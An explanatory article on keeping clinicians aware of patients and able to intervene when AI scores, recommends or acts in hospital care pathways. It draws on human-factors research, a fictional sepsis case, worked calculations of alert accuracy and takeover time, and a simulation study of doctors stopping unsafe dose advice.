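# Designing AI-supported care pathways so that practitioners stay aware and can intervene

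## What an AI-supported care pathway asks of practitioners

A care pathway is the planned sequence of assessments, decisions, treatments and handovers for one type of patient, such as people recovering from bowel surgery or starting treatment for depression. Hospitals and clinics now use artificial intelligence (AI) in some pathways to estimate how likely a patient is to get worse, suggest a drug, adjust a dose or phone the patient at home. A nurse, doctor, therapist or social worker is still responsible for the patient's care, and has to know what is happening to the patient and be able to step in when the patient's condition or the software's output starts to become dangerous.

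The European Pathway Association's *About care pathways* restricts the term to a well-defined group of patients over a well-defined period. The same page mentions 17 different names for the idea, including "clinical pathway" and "care map", and a literature review that found 84 definitions. A pathway in the Association's sense has explicit goals, puts the team's activities in order, helps staff and family talk to each other, and includes a record of "variances", where a patient departs from the plan. Most of the difficulty lies in these variances, because planners write a pathway for the typical patient, and a practitioner's judgement matters most when a patient stops being typical.

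### Where AI comes in

AI does four jobs on a pathway: it scores risk, recommends an action, carries out an action, or talks with the patient.

A risk score turns a patient's record into a number, and it can be calculated without AI. The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors in Britain, published the current hand-calculated version in 2017 as *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2*. A nurse takes six measurements (breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature), gives each one points according to how far it is from normal, adds two points if the patient needs extra oxygen, and adds up the points. An early warning system is software that calculates a patient's risk of deterioration and alerts staff when it is high. The AI versions can also use laboratory results and other parts of the record, and they usually produce a probability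 rather than a points total.

Some systems recommend an action, such as ordering a blood culture or lowering a dose, and wait for somebody to agree. Others act automatically. A closed-loop device, such as an automated insulin pump, measures a bodily variable and adjusts treatment to control it. Other automatic actions are more administrative. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) mentions a programme in Utah that lets AI models refill prescriptions. A third group of systems talks with patients, by voice or text, to check on them or answer common questions. The same paper points out that no member of the clinical team sits in on each of these conversations.

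The practitioner's work depends on what the AI system does. If it produces a score, the practitioner interprets it, and if it makes a recommendation, the practitioner judges whether to follow it. If it acts automatically, the practitioner has to monitor it, which is a different kind of work. If it converses with patients, the practitioner may have nothing to monitor and must rely on the system to detect that a patient is in trouble and call for help.

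### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The same software can run under different degrees of human control. For example, a program might detect possible deterioration in a ward patient and be able to call a rapid response team, the critical-care staff who come to assess such patients. With a human in the loop, the program calls the team only after a nurse approves. With a human on the loop, the program calls the team itself while the nurse watches and can cancel the call. With the human out of the loop, the program calls the team and nobody reviews the decision. A graphic from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) ranks these arrangements from more human oversight to less.

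People use "on the loop" in two ways. In the AMIA graphic, a person supervises the system and intervenes if needed. Poursoltan and colleagues use the term for oversight that may involve staff reviewing selected actions shortly after the system has taken them. The difference hardly matters for an appointment reminder, but it matters a great deal for a drug infusion, because someone watching live can stop the dose, while someone reading the log the next morning can only stop the next one. When a patient is getting worse, live supervision is the useful meaning. Poursoltan and colleagues recognize the problem, and one of their questions for such systems is whether staff detect errors while they can still correct them.

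"Human in the loop" is also a vague term. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* calls the concept "widely endorsed but poorly defined", which is a problem now that laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of some systems. A nurse who approves forty suggestions in an hour is technically in the loop, but whether she controls anything depends on what she knows about the patients.

### Situational awareness at the bedside

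Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this knowledge situational awareness (or situation awareness). A practitioner who has it knows what is happening to the patient, what that means and what is likely to happen next. These three levels come from Mica Endsley, an American human-factors researcher. In *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Human Decision Making*, Endsley (1994) had pilots, air traffic controllers and plant operators in mind, but the levels also apply to a hospital ward with little adjustment.

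At the level of perception, a nurse notices a pulse of 104, a breathing rate of 21 and an untouched lunch tray. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* applies Endsley's scheme to medicine and lists the sources of such information as the patient's words and appearance, monitors, charts and talk within the team. Software can access only some of these sources. Nurses also rely on touch and smell, and *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills*, a 2026 review, includes a description of feeling a patient's forehead and noticing an irregular pulse under the fingers.

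Understanding means interpreting the signs together in light of a goal. Each reading above has a harmless explanation two days after an operation, but in a patient with a fresh join in his bowel, all of them together may mean infection. Endsley notes that a novice may perceive everything an experienced colleague does and still understand far less.

Projecting means predicting how the patient's condition will change over the next minutes and hours. A nurse who expects a patient to need intensive care by midnight can ask at nine whether a bed is available, while someone is still on duty to answer.

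A risk score is a forecast, even though it appears on the screen next to the pulse, like one more fact to perceive. A nurse who has only the score has the projection level without the perception or understanding that should support it. She can't tell which signs produced the score or whether they make sense for this patient, and she will struggle to explain it to a doctor on the phone.

On a ward, as Endsley says of teams generally, each member must know everything their own duties require, even if a colleague already knows it. She also points out that a sound decision can rest on a mistaken understanding of the situation. Her example is the *USS Vincennes*, an American warship whose crew shot down a passenger aircraft that they believed was hostile. On her reading, the crew's error was in identifying the aircraft, not in the rule they followed for dealing with a hostile one. A clinician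 can likewise follow a protocol exactly for a condition that the patient does not have. Endsley adds that automation won't remove the need for awareness and may increase it, because people who no longer work with the information themselves are less likely to keep track of it.

### Override, takeover and escalation to a colleague

A practitioner who disagrees with a system, or fears for a patient, can respond in ways that make quite different demands.

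An override rejects or changes one output. For example, a doctor dismisses an alert or halves a suggested dose, and the system carries on as before. To do this well, she needs enough time to form a view about that one output.

Takeover is a bigger step, in which the practitioner switches the system off or sets it aside and does its task herself, for example by stopping an automated insulin pump and dosing by hand. She then has to know what the pump has been doing, how much insulin is still active in the patient's body and what the next reading is likely to be. She also needs the skill to dose by hand, possibly after months of a device doing it for her.

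Escalation passes the case to someone with more authority or skill, and the hospital's rules usually specify when. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) requires a nurse to inform the medical team immediately and request an urgent assessment when a patient's total is 5 or more. At 7 or more, it calls for an emergency assessment by a team with critical-care skills. It also says that a professional's concern about a patient should override the score, so a nurse may call for help even when the total is 1. Escalation requires the nurse to pass on her understanding of the patient's condition and someone to come. Software can also escalate. A conversational system may transfer a worrying call to a nurse, and some risk models can withhold a prediction when a patient differs too much from the data they were trained on.

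### When the patient and the output come apart

Hospital staff usually say a situation escalates when the patient's condition moves towards danger. A system's output can also escalate, as when a risk score climbs, alerts arrive faster than anyone can answer them, or an automatic pump gives a little more insulin every hour. Designers hope the output will match changes in the patient's condition, and much of the time it presumably does, but it may not, for ordinary reasons.

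The software has only the patient's record to work from. For a patient with a NEWS total of 1 to 4, the Royal College of Physicians asks for observations at least every four to six hours, and the patient's condition can change between observations without changing the score. The College also warns that NEWS may be unreliable in people with spinal cord injuries, because nerve damage can make their pulse, temperature and blood pressure fluctuate. A record can wrongly suggest a problem too, as when a loose sensor repeatedly sets off an alarm through the night for a patient who is asleep and well.

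Automatic treatment can also hide a patient's decline. Infection tends to raise the body's need for insulin. A closed-loop pump meets that need, so the glucose reading stays in range while the patient gets sicker. The only visible sign of trouble is the rising insulin dose, so a practitioner who checks only glucose will be falsely reassured.

A high score can also seem to have been wrong when an alert leads staff to treat a patient early and the patient stays well. Poursoltan and colleagues describe this as a difficulty for researchers, but it must confuse nurses as well. A nurse who has responded to ten alerts and seen no patient deteriorate cannot tell whether the alerts were false or her responses worked.

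Automation bias and complacency make these gaps harder to notice. Automation bias is believing an automated output more than the evidence warrants, without checking it. Complacency is watching an automated system less often or less carefully because one trusts it.

### An invented case: Mr Lund's evening

Mr Lund, a fictional patient, is 68. Surgeons removed part of his bowel two days ago, and he is now developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. His readings, the software's percentages and the speed of his illness are also invented. The NEWS totals come from applying the bands in the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) to his readings.

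The patient's ward has an AI early warning system. Every 15 minutes, it recalculates his risk of deterioration from whatever his electronic record contains. When the risk reaches 50%, it sends an alert and a recommendation to his nurse's phone. The system cannot call anyone else, so any escalation depends on the nurse.

| Time | Mr Lund | NEWS total | Software's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Pulse 94, breathing rate 18, temperature 37.7 °C, blood pressure 126, oxygen saturation 97% | 1 | 6% |
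| 16:00 | Clammy, "not himself"; no new readings | (1) | 6% |
| 18:00 | Pulse 104, breathing rate 21, temperature 38.2 °C, blood pressure 116, oxygen saturation 96% | 4 | 22% |
| 20:50 | Pulse 109, breathing rate 23, temperature 38.5 °C, blood pressure 106, oxygen saturation 95% | 6 | 58% |
| 21:50 | Pulse 122, breathing rate 26, temperature 38.7 °C, blood pressure 94, oxygen saturation 94% on extra oxygen, newly confused | 14 | 81% |

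At 14:00 the patient and the screen agree. Both look fine.

By 16:00 the figure on the screen no longer matches Mr Lund's condition. His daughter tells the day nurse that he isn't himself, and the nurse notices that his forehead is clammy. She glances at the screen, which shows 6% and "updated 15:45". The system last calculated the figure at that time, but the readings it used are two hours old. If she dismisses these signs because of the 6%, she is showing automation bias. She could take a fresh set of observations or call a doctor, but two other patients are waiting and the next round is due at 18:00 anyway. She records neither the daughter's concern nor the clammy forehead.

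The 18:00 readings are worse. With a total of 4, the nurse must decide whether to watch him more closely or escalate, and the software sends no alert at 22%. She has perceived the change but may not understand it, because a mild fever and a quick pulse are easy to attribute to the operation. The trend since 14:00 is more informative than either number alone, but the ward's screen displays only the latest figure.

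At the 19:30 shift change, the day nurse says, "Bed 9, bit of a temperature, no alerts." This is accurate but leaves out the clammy skin and the daughter's remark, so the night nurse starts with a less complete picture than his colleague had at four o'clock. He may also check on Mr Lund less often because the system has raised no alerts, which would be complacency.

At 20:40 a routine blood test result reaches the record and raises the estimated risk to 58%. The night nurse's phone buzzes. It has already buzzed twice this evening for patients who turned out to be well, so he finishes what he is doing before going to Mr Lund's bed at 20:50. The NEWS total is now 6. For a patient at high risk of infection, the College advises staff to "think sepsis" at a total of 5 or more. The nurse considers sepsis and phones the doctor on duty.

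The doctor is busy with a bleeding patient on another floor. The night nurse gives her the number, 58%, but can only partly explain what is behind it when she asks. To her it sounds like a fever after surgery, with a slightly better than even chance of something worse. She says she will come when she can. The nurse is now aware of the risk but lacks control over the treatment, since only a doctor on this ward can prescribe the antibiotics he thinks Mr Lund needs. He could call the rapid response team over her head, and the College's rule about concern would justify it, but she has just told him that she is coming.

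An hour later Mr Lund doesn't know where he is. New confusion alone scores 3 points, and his total is 14. The nurse calls the rapid response team, which arrives at 22:05.

For the first four hours and 40 minutes of the six hours after the daughter spoke, the software gave no warning, and two people at the bedside had the most useful information. A better algorithm, or a place in the record for a nurse's worry, might have shortened that period. In the last 85 minutes, the alert was correct and the nurse understood it, but nobody who could treat the patient was free to come. The College recommends that staff who respond to scores of 5 or more put that duty ahead of their other work, which software cannot arrange.

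The hospital could instead have put the nurse on the loop and let the software page the rapid response team itself at 50%. The software would then have paged the team about Mr Lund at 20:40, but also about the two patients who were well. After enough evenings like that, the team might respond more slowly.

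## Why supervising an automated system weakens awareness

If the hospital lets the software page the team, the night nurse's job becomes supervising a system that is usually right. Psychologists studied this kind of work long before hospitals had AI, mostly in cockpits and industrial plants. They found that even conscientious people tend to do it badly, because supervising gives them little chance to build the knowledge they need to intervene.

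*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) set out the reasons, and human-factors researchers still draw on its arguments. Bainbridge wrote about process plants, where an automatic controller keeps the process steady and a human operator takes over if it can't. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate every task they can. This leaves operators with what Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and the designers may have given little thought to helping them do those tasks.

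### What the operator loses

One thing operators lose is manual skill, which fades without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent months watching a controller may handle the plant like a beginner when he takes over. He also needs more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong, and he may be unable to tell whether a swing comes from the fault or from his own correction. Insulin acts slowly, so a nurse who goes back to dosing by hand after a year of automated pumps finds out late if she has misjudged a dose.

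Operators also lose their knowledge of how the process behaves. They acquire it by trying things and seeing what happens, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace that experience. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and whose successors would lack their skills. Hospitals may be at that stage now, since most of the doctors who judge AI sepsis scores learned to recognize sepsis without them.

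An operator in control also keeps a mental picture of the current state of the process. This picture consists more of conclusions than raw readings, and covers what the process is about to do and what the operator plans to do about it. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it up. Someone who has to take over from an automatic controller immediately doesn't have time to do this, and has to act on very little information.

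Even an operator who only has to watch the system and call a supervisor has difficulty staying attentive. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm therefore has to monitor the display, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Some managers made operators write down the readings at intervals, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. The half-hour limit probably applies better to a technician watching heart tracings in a remote room than to a ward nurse, who rarely looks at one screen for that long. The nurse is more likely to stop looking because the system has been right for weeks.

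Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in installing a machine because it makes better decisions than people, then asking a plant operator to check those decisions. Operators can't repeat the machine's calculations in time, so they can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was too weak for the task, that check may be unreliable too. A doctor who reviews a risk estimate based on dozens of variables has the same problem.

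An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it, as the insulin pump hides an infection. Bainbridge proposed that the controller should monitor its own unusual adjustments, and that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

Her other remedies add expense or reduce efficiency. If stopping a process is simple and cheap, the system should stop it automatically. Aircraft in flight and patients have to be stabilized instead. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly in every shift or, if managers found that laughable, giving operators simulator practice. When a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, she wanted the computer to use methods and a speed the person can follow, even if faster methods exist. She also thought the most reliable systems might need the most operator training, because their operators would almost never practise on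 a real fault.

Bainbridge based her argument on reasoning and a few experiments, none of them in hospitals. A ward has one advantage over the control rooms she described, because nurses still wash patients, help them to the toilet and talk to them. These tasks keep nurses informed about their patients even when software does the monitoring. A hospital would lose that advantage if it used the software to justify fewer bedside visits.

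### Losing track of the patient, and of the machine

Someone who has to take over from a system they were supervising performs more slowly or less well than someone who was doing the task all along. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from specialists' rules, and then made it fail. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The results suggested that awareness fell mainly because people went from working with information actively to receiving it passively, although complacency and poorer feedback from the task were other possible causes. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they kept.

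If awareness weakens mainly because staff no longer have to work out what is happening themselves, telling them to pay attention will not do much good. A doctor who reads a machine-written summary of the night may have the same facts as a colleague who pieced the story together from the chart, and still understand less of it. Bainbridge wondered whether a display that makes everything obvious might similarly teach an operator very little, since people remember information better when they have had to think about what it means.

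A supervisor also has to keep track of the machine. Many automatic systems have modes, in which the same input produces different behaviour, and mode confusion means believing that the system is in one mode when it is in another. Endsley cites an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. At an assumed approach speed of 140 knots, that angle is equivalent to about 800 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have been descending about four times as fast as they intended. Endsley describes this in her slides as only a possible mode error. She also lists a Boeing 737 that crashed on take-off at LaGuardia in 1989 after someone accidentally disarmed the automatic throttle. An infusion pump that looks much the same in automatic and manual operation makes similar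 mistakes more likely.

Anaesthesia was the natural place to bring these ideas into medicine, since anaesthetists use machines to control an unconscious patient's breathing and circulation. David Gaba, an anaesthetist at Stanford University, did so in 1995 with his colleagues Howard and Small. They wrote that an anaesthetist must stay aware of subtle cues, evolving situations and special knowledge. A subtle cue might be a slight change in the colour of the blood in the wound, and an evolving situation might be slow bleeding. Special knowledge could be that this patient was hard to intubate last time. Monitoring software that tracks trends might detect slow bleeding well, but it may never receive information about the blood's colour or the patient's airway. Gaba and his colleagues used real and simulated cases to show that awareness matters in anaesthesia, and they proposed using simulators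 to study and teach it. Simulators became important for research on automation because an experimenter can make a simulated machine fail without hurting anybody.

### How much to automate

Designers can choose how far to automate each part of a job, from fully manual to fully automatic. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the parts into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Mr Lund's ward automated the analysis and the recommendation and left the rest to people. A closed-loop insulin pump automates all four to a high degree.

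Parasuraman and colleagues want designers to judge a system primarily by how it affects human performance. They treat its reliability and the consequences of wrong actions as secondary, though a hospital buying software would probably ask about accuracy first.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which rises when a system does more of one part of a job or takes on later parts, such as selecting the action. The meta-analysis found that a higher degree of automation went with better performance while the system worked and worse performance when it failed. They call this pattern the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that the higher a tree is, the harder it falls.

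Few of the original experiments had reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the versions of the system within each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the results as well, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means that each increase in automation went with a better result, −1 means that each went with a worse one, and 0 means no relation. The average score was +0.51 for routine performance, across 16 experiments, and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down, across nine.

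For awareness, the average over 11 experiments was −0.29. Awareness fell with more automation in five of them, was unaffected in four and rose in two. In one of those two, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber found higher awareness when the computer made the decisions. A person who doesn't have to choose may have more attention left for the situation. The average supports the theory, but not strongly enough to predict how a particular system will affect awareness.

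The pattern was much stronger in the six experiments that compared automated analysis with automated selection of an action. The figure for routine performance rose to +0.68, and the figure for performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The researchers suggest that people remember a situation better when they choose the action themselves. If so, a score that hospital nurses must interpret would carry less of this risk than a recommendation they merely approve. The researchers found no moderate degree of automation that provided the benefits without the drawbacks.

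The figure of −0.90 comes from at most six experiments. Only three experiments in the whole set used experts in a realistic simulation, and most of the others used students. A student who has practised a computer task for an hour has much less knowledge to fall back on than a nurse with ten years on surgical wards. The nurse also has more skill to lose, and it can fade over years, which no short experiment can measure.

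The American aviation regulator, the FAA, tells designers to automate a function only if this improves performance without reducing people's involvement or awareness. If the meta-analysis is right, few highly automated systems would meet that standard. According to more optimistic guidance in slides from the American space agency, NASA, transparency can reduce the problems when a highly automated system fails. The meta-analysis found no effect of better displays, but it included too few experiments to rule one out.

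### Measuring awareness by freezing a simulation

To test whether supervising an automated system weakens awareness, researchers need to measure what someone knows at a given moment. The best-known method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Participants work in a simulator, which stops without warning and blanks its screens. They then answer questions about the situation, and the researchers compare the answers with the simulator's record.

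If a simulation of Mr Lund's evening were stopped at 18:10, his nurse could be asked "What is his breathing rate?", "Is he better or worse than at 14:00?" and "What NEWS total do you expect at 20:00?" These questions test perception, understanding and projection, in that order. A nurse who answers 21, "worse" and "5 or more" knows what is going on, whether or not she has called a doctor. Stopping the simulation also reveals when a nurse doesn't know what is going on but her patient is doing well by luck.

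The technique tests memory, but a nurse who knows exactly where to find a breathing rate may not need to remember it. Researchers also decide in advance which facts matter, so they may miss an unusual observation that an experienced nurse relies on. Most of this evidence comes from simulators because researchers cannot pause work on a real ward.

The main dispute about the lumberjack effect centers on the choice of measure. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effect with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. Crews ran test procedures on a computerized system, in one manual and three increasingly automated versions, and had to deal with faults such as a valve that would not close. As automation increased, performance did not suffer and awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded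 that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues object that the study asked operators which plant variables were important at that moment, whereas SAGAT would have asked for the variables' current values. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues also point out that the study had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance. They add that the operators did rate themselves as more out of the loop as automation increased.

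The most useful objection for medicine is that the nuclear study tested a fault in the plant while the support system kept working, whereas the lumberjack effect is about the support system itself failing. On a ward, the first kind of failure would be a patient developing sepsis while the software works properly, and the second would be the software showing a score of 6% because its readings are two hours old. More automation could easily help staff deal with the sepsis but make them worse at dealing with the outdated score. If so, both sides could be right, and a hospital would have to test each kind of failure separately.

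Jamieson and Skraaning also think that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple laboratory tasks can't predict performance in them. Driving research does little to settle the question. Vasta and Biondi (2025) report in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some studies found that partial automation disturbed drivers' workload, while others found workload about the same as in manual driving. Even Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect's relevance to complex real work remains open.

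### Does "lost awareness" explain anything?

Some critics think the concept of situation awareness is itself flawed. In *Situation awareness: Proceed with caution* (1995), John Flach objected that investigators explain a pilot's error by saying he had lost awareness, then cite the error as evidence that he had lost it. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who worked on aviation accidents, has also called this reasoning circular. He adds that an investigator who knows the outcome can always list facts that the pilot should have noticed.

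*Three Quarters of Preventable Patient Harm Stems from Situation Awareness Breakdowns* (Tscholl, Hunn and Gasciauskaite, 2024) presents loss of awareness as a major cause of harm. But a reviewer who reads about a patient's death will nearly always find something that a clinician failed to perceive, understand or foresee, because those categories cover almost everything that comes before an action. The high percentage may therefore reflect how broad the categories are, and a hospital can't use it to decide whether to buy better displays or hire more nurses.

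Endsley answers the charge of circularity by arguing that researchers can measure awareness separately from performance. They can pause a simulation, question a nurse, and record her answers before anyone knows how she will treat the patient. They can then test whether low awareness predicts poor decisions. The experiments in the meta-analysis that found no loss of awareness show that the theory can fail a test. This seems a good answer for experiments, but it doesn't apply to incident reports that infer lost awareness from the harm, so those reports deserve less weight.

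Neville Stanton, a British human-factors researcher, objects that the concept locates awareness in one person's head. In his distributed version, awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment, each holding different pieces and passing them on when needed. On this view, the weak point in Mr Lund's care that evening was the handover, which a test of each nurse separately could have missed.

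Endsley answers that her theory already covers teams, and that a chart or a computer can hold information without being aware of anything, so somebody still has to understand it. The two views lead to compatible designs here. Stanton's focuses on what the day nurse passes on, and Endsley's on whether the night nurse has understood it by the time he must act.

Dekker's *The ironies of human factors* (2025), published on his website, argues that the field treats variation in how people work as a liability, although training, procedures and automation would rarely succeed without it. The day nurse got the earliest clue by touching Mr Lund's forehead at 16:00, when no observation was due. A pathway that controlled nurses' routines more tightly might have prevented this.

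### Illustrative calculation 1: how many alerts are true

The next three calculations use invented numbers to show how the parts of a design affect each other. They do not measure how well any real system performs.

A 27-bed ward has roughly 10,000 patient-days a year, counting one for each patient on each day. Suppose that patients deteriorate on 2% of them, or 200 cases, and that the software sends at most one alert per patient-day. It detects 70% of deteriorating patients (its sensitivity) and correctly sends no alert for 90% of stable patients (its specificity).

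The software detects 140 of the 200 cases and misses 60. It also sends false alerts for 10% of the 9,800 stable patient-days, which is 980. Of its 1,120 alerts, 140 are true, so the positive predictive value is 12.5%, or one in eight. With sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and a share *p* of patients deteriorating, the formula is:

positive predictive value = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

The false alerts occur mostly because deterioration is rare. If 10% of patient-days involved deterioration, as they might on a ward with sicker patients, the same software would have a positive predictive value of 44%. A supplier who tested it on such a ward could truthfully advertise that figure, even though the value on the surgical ward would be lower.

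The hospital can also change the threshold at which the software sends an alert. Plausible results might look like this:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases detected | Cases missed | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 50% | 97% | 100 | 100 | 294 | 25.4% |
| Original | 70% | 90% | 140 | 60 | 980 | 12.5% |
| Lower | 85% | 75% | 170 | 30 | 2,450 | 6.5% |

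Lowering the threshold from the higher setting to the original one detects 40 more cases but produces 726 more alerts, or 18 for each extra case. Reducing it further to the lower setting produces 50 more alerts for each extra case.

These figures assume that staff respond to every alert. If they respond to 90% of alerts at the higher threshold, they reach 90 deteriorating patients. To reach as many, they would have to respond to at least 64% of alerts at the original threshold and 53% at the lower one. A nurse who has learned that seven alerts in eight are false may respond to fewer than that, and the more sensitive setting would then help fewer patients. Hospital trials have measured how often alerts are true and how staff respond to them.

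The calculation also shows how much "no alerts" should reassure a nurse at a handover. If the software gives no alert, the chance that an average patient on the ward is deteriorating falls from 2% to about 0.7%. But suppose that a patient's clammy skin and his daughter's worry have already raised the chance to 20%. If the software's errors are unrelated to those signs, the absence of an alert lowers the chance only to 7.7%. That is still almost four times the ward average, so the nurse should remain concerned.

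### Illustrative calculation 2: a second check that isn't independent

Hospitals often justify an AI system by saying that a clinician will check it. Suppose the AI misses 10% of deteriorating patients and a clinician working alone misses 20%. A patient gets help if either detects the problem. If their errors are independent, the clinician misses a fifth of the patients the AI missed, so together they miss 10% × 20% = 2%.

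Suppose that automation bias leads the clinician to simply copy the AI in 60% of cases. The pair then miss 10% of those cases, as the AI would alone, and 2% of the rest. Their overall miss rate is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%, so among 1,000 deteriorating patients, 68 go unnoticed when the hospital expected 20.

A pair that misses 6.8% of cases still does much better than the clinician alone, so copying an accurate system isn't foolish, but it becomes dangerous where the system is weak. If the AI missed 40% of cases in people with spinal cord injuries, whose readings are hard to interpret, the same amount of copying would lead the pair to miss 27%, against 20% for the clinician without any AI. The pair does worse than the clinician alone once the AI misses more than about 29%. Even when the AI's average accuracy is excellent, one group of patients may be safer if the hospital switches it off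 for them.

The clinician and the software may also make the same errors without any copying, because they read the same record. If the patients whom the AI misses are the difficult ones, and the clinician misses half of them, even careful checking leaves 5% unnoticed. A nurse who examines the patient before looking at the score gives a more independent second opinion than one who rereads the chart. However, independent checks also lead to more false alarms when either party can raise one. If each wrongly suspects 10% of stable patients, and does so independently, staff will respond to 19% of them.

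### Illustrative calculation 3: whether there is time to take over

Suppose an alert comes 40 minutes before a patient suffers serious harm. A doctor elsewhere in the building takes 5 minutes to notice it, 5 to arrive, 10 to find out what has been happening, 5 to decide what to do and 20 to give the treatment. That adds up to 45 minutes, so even though nobody has done anything wrong, she is 5 minutes too late.

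The practitioner needs the 10 minutes to reorient because they have been out of the loop, and the operators Bainbridge described sometimes allowed themselves longer. If a good display and a clear account from the nurse cut this to 4 minutes, the total falls to 39. That meets the limit with only a minute to spare, which a slow lift would use up.

A fairer comparison allows for variation. Assume that each of the five steps varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, so that it usually falls within 3 minutes either way. The total then has a standard deviation of 6.7 minutes, and if it follows a normal distribution, the chance of being late is:

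| Design | Minutes needed | Minutes available | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 | 40 | 77% |
| Reorientation takes 4 minutes | 39 | 40 | 44% |
| Alert comes 10 minutes earlier | 45 | 50 | 23% |
| Both changes | 39 | 50 | 5% |

A plan that works on average can therefore fail almost half the time. The earlier alert usually requires a lower threshold, which produces more false alerts, so it may not be the better single change it appears to be. If the false alerts lead the doctor to take 15 minutes to notice an alert instead of 5, she is 5 minutes late again.

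A nurse who has followed the patient all evening doesn't have to get to the bedside or catch up on the case. She needs 5 minutes to notice the alert, 5 to decide and 20 to treat, which leaves 10 minutes to spare. This extra time only helps if the hospital lets her start the treatment, which Mr Lund's nurse was not allowed to do.

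## Experiments on whether clinicians stop unsafe AI advice

Even with the time and authority to intervene, a practitioner has to notice that the software is wrong. Researchers can test this by planting bad advice and counting how often clinicians follow it. The results vary widely. Intensive-care doctors in a London simulation rejected most of the dangerous doses recommended on a screen. Inexperienced radiologists normally rated four in five mammograms correctly, but only one in five when the image came with a wrong suggestion.

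### A simulated intensive-care ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive-care doctors, one at a time, in a simulation suite at Imperial College London. The room had a mannequin, a working bedside monitor, a paper chart and a handover note, and a researcher played the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and had to set the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels).

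The doctor first examined the patient, named both doses, rated her confidence and said whether she wanted a senior colleague's opinion. A large screen then displayed the AI's recommendation. She said how far she agreed with it and gave her doses again. Finally, she said whether she would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The researchers added this question because a doctor can disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous. The question also changes her role from making the decision herself (in the loop) to supervising a machine that acts unless she stops it (on the loop).

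The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, without using an AI. Each doctor received four safe and two unsafe ones, and the first was always safe so that the doctor would start with some trust in the tool. The unsafe recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses of one or both drugs, such as a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high and whose infected heart valves were leaking.

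The doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. So they could tell unsafe advice from safe advice, but about 13 unsafe doses would still have reached patients.

In the abstract, the researchers report a higher figure, with 92% of clinicians rejecting unsafe advice, against 29% for safe advice. The 92% includes doctors who did not stop the dose but asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that the senior would probably stop it, while the 29% includes only doctors who stopped the dose themselves. Doctors also asked for a senior opinion after 36% of the safe recommendations, so a comparable figure for safe advice would be between 36% and 65%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The assumption about seniors is also a little optimistic, because seniors in the study failed to stop 17% of the unsafe doses, and a real senior may be busy on another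 floor, like the doctor Mr Lund's nurse phoned.

Juniors, with less than five years in intensive care, stopped 79% of unsafe doses and seniors stopped 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (These two figures don't quite average to the overall 83%.) Juniors asked for a second opinion much more often, in 70% of cases compared with 28% for seniors. Counting those requests, juniors did about as well as seniors. Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may be suitable for junior doctors only where senior advice is available. That seems right, but it makes the tool's safety depend on the staffing rota.

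Stopping 29% of safe advice would be a serious problem if unsafe advice were rare. Suppose a real system gave 1,000 recommendations and ten were unsafe. Doctors who behaved as they did in the simulation would stop about eight of the ten and 287 of the 990 safe ones, so fewer than 3% of their interventions would prevent harm. Not all of the 287 would be mistakes, because nobody knows the best dose in sepsis, and the doctors' own starting doses for the same patient varied widely. But a team that stops a system's advice this often will probably either switch the system off or learn to intervene less.

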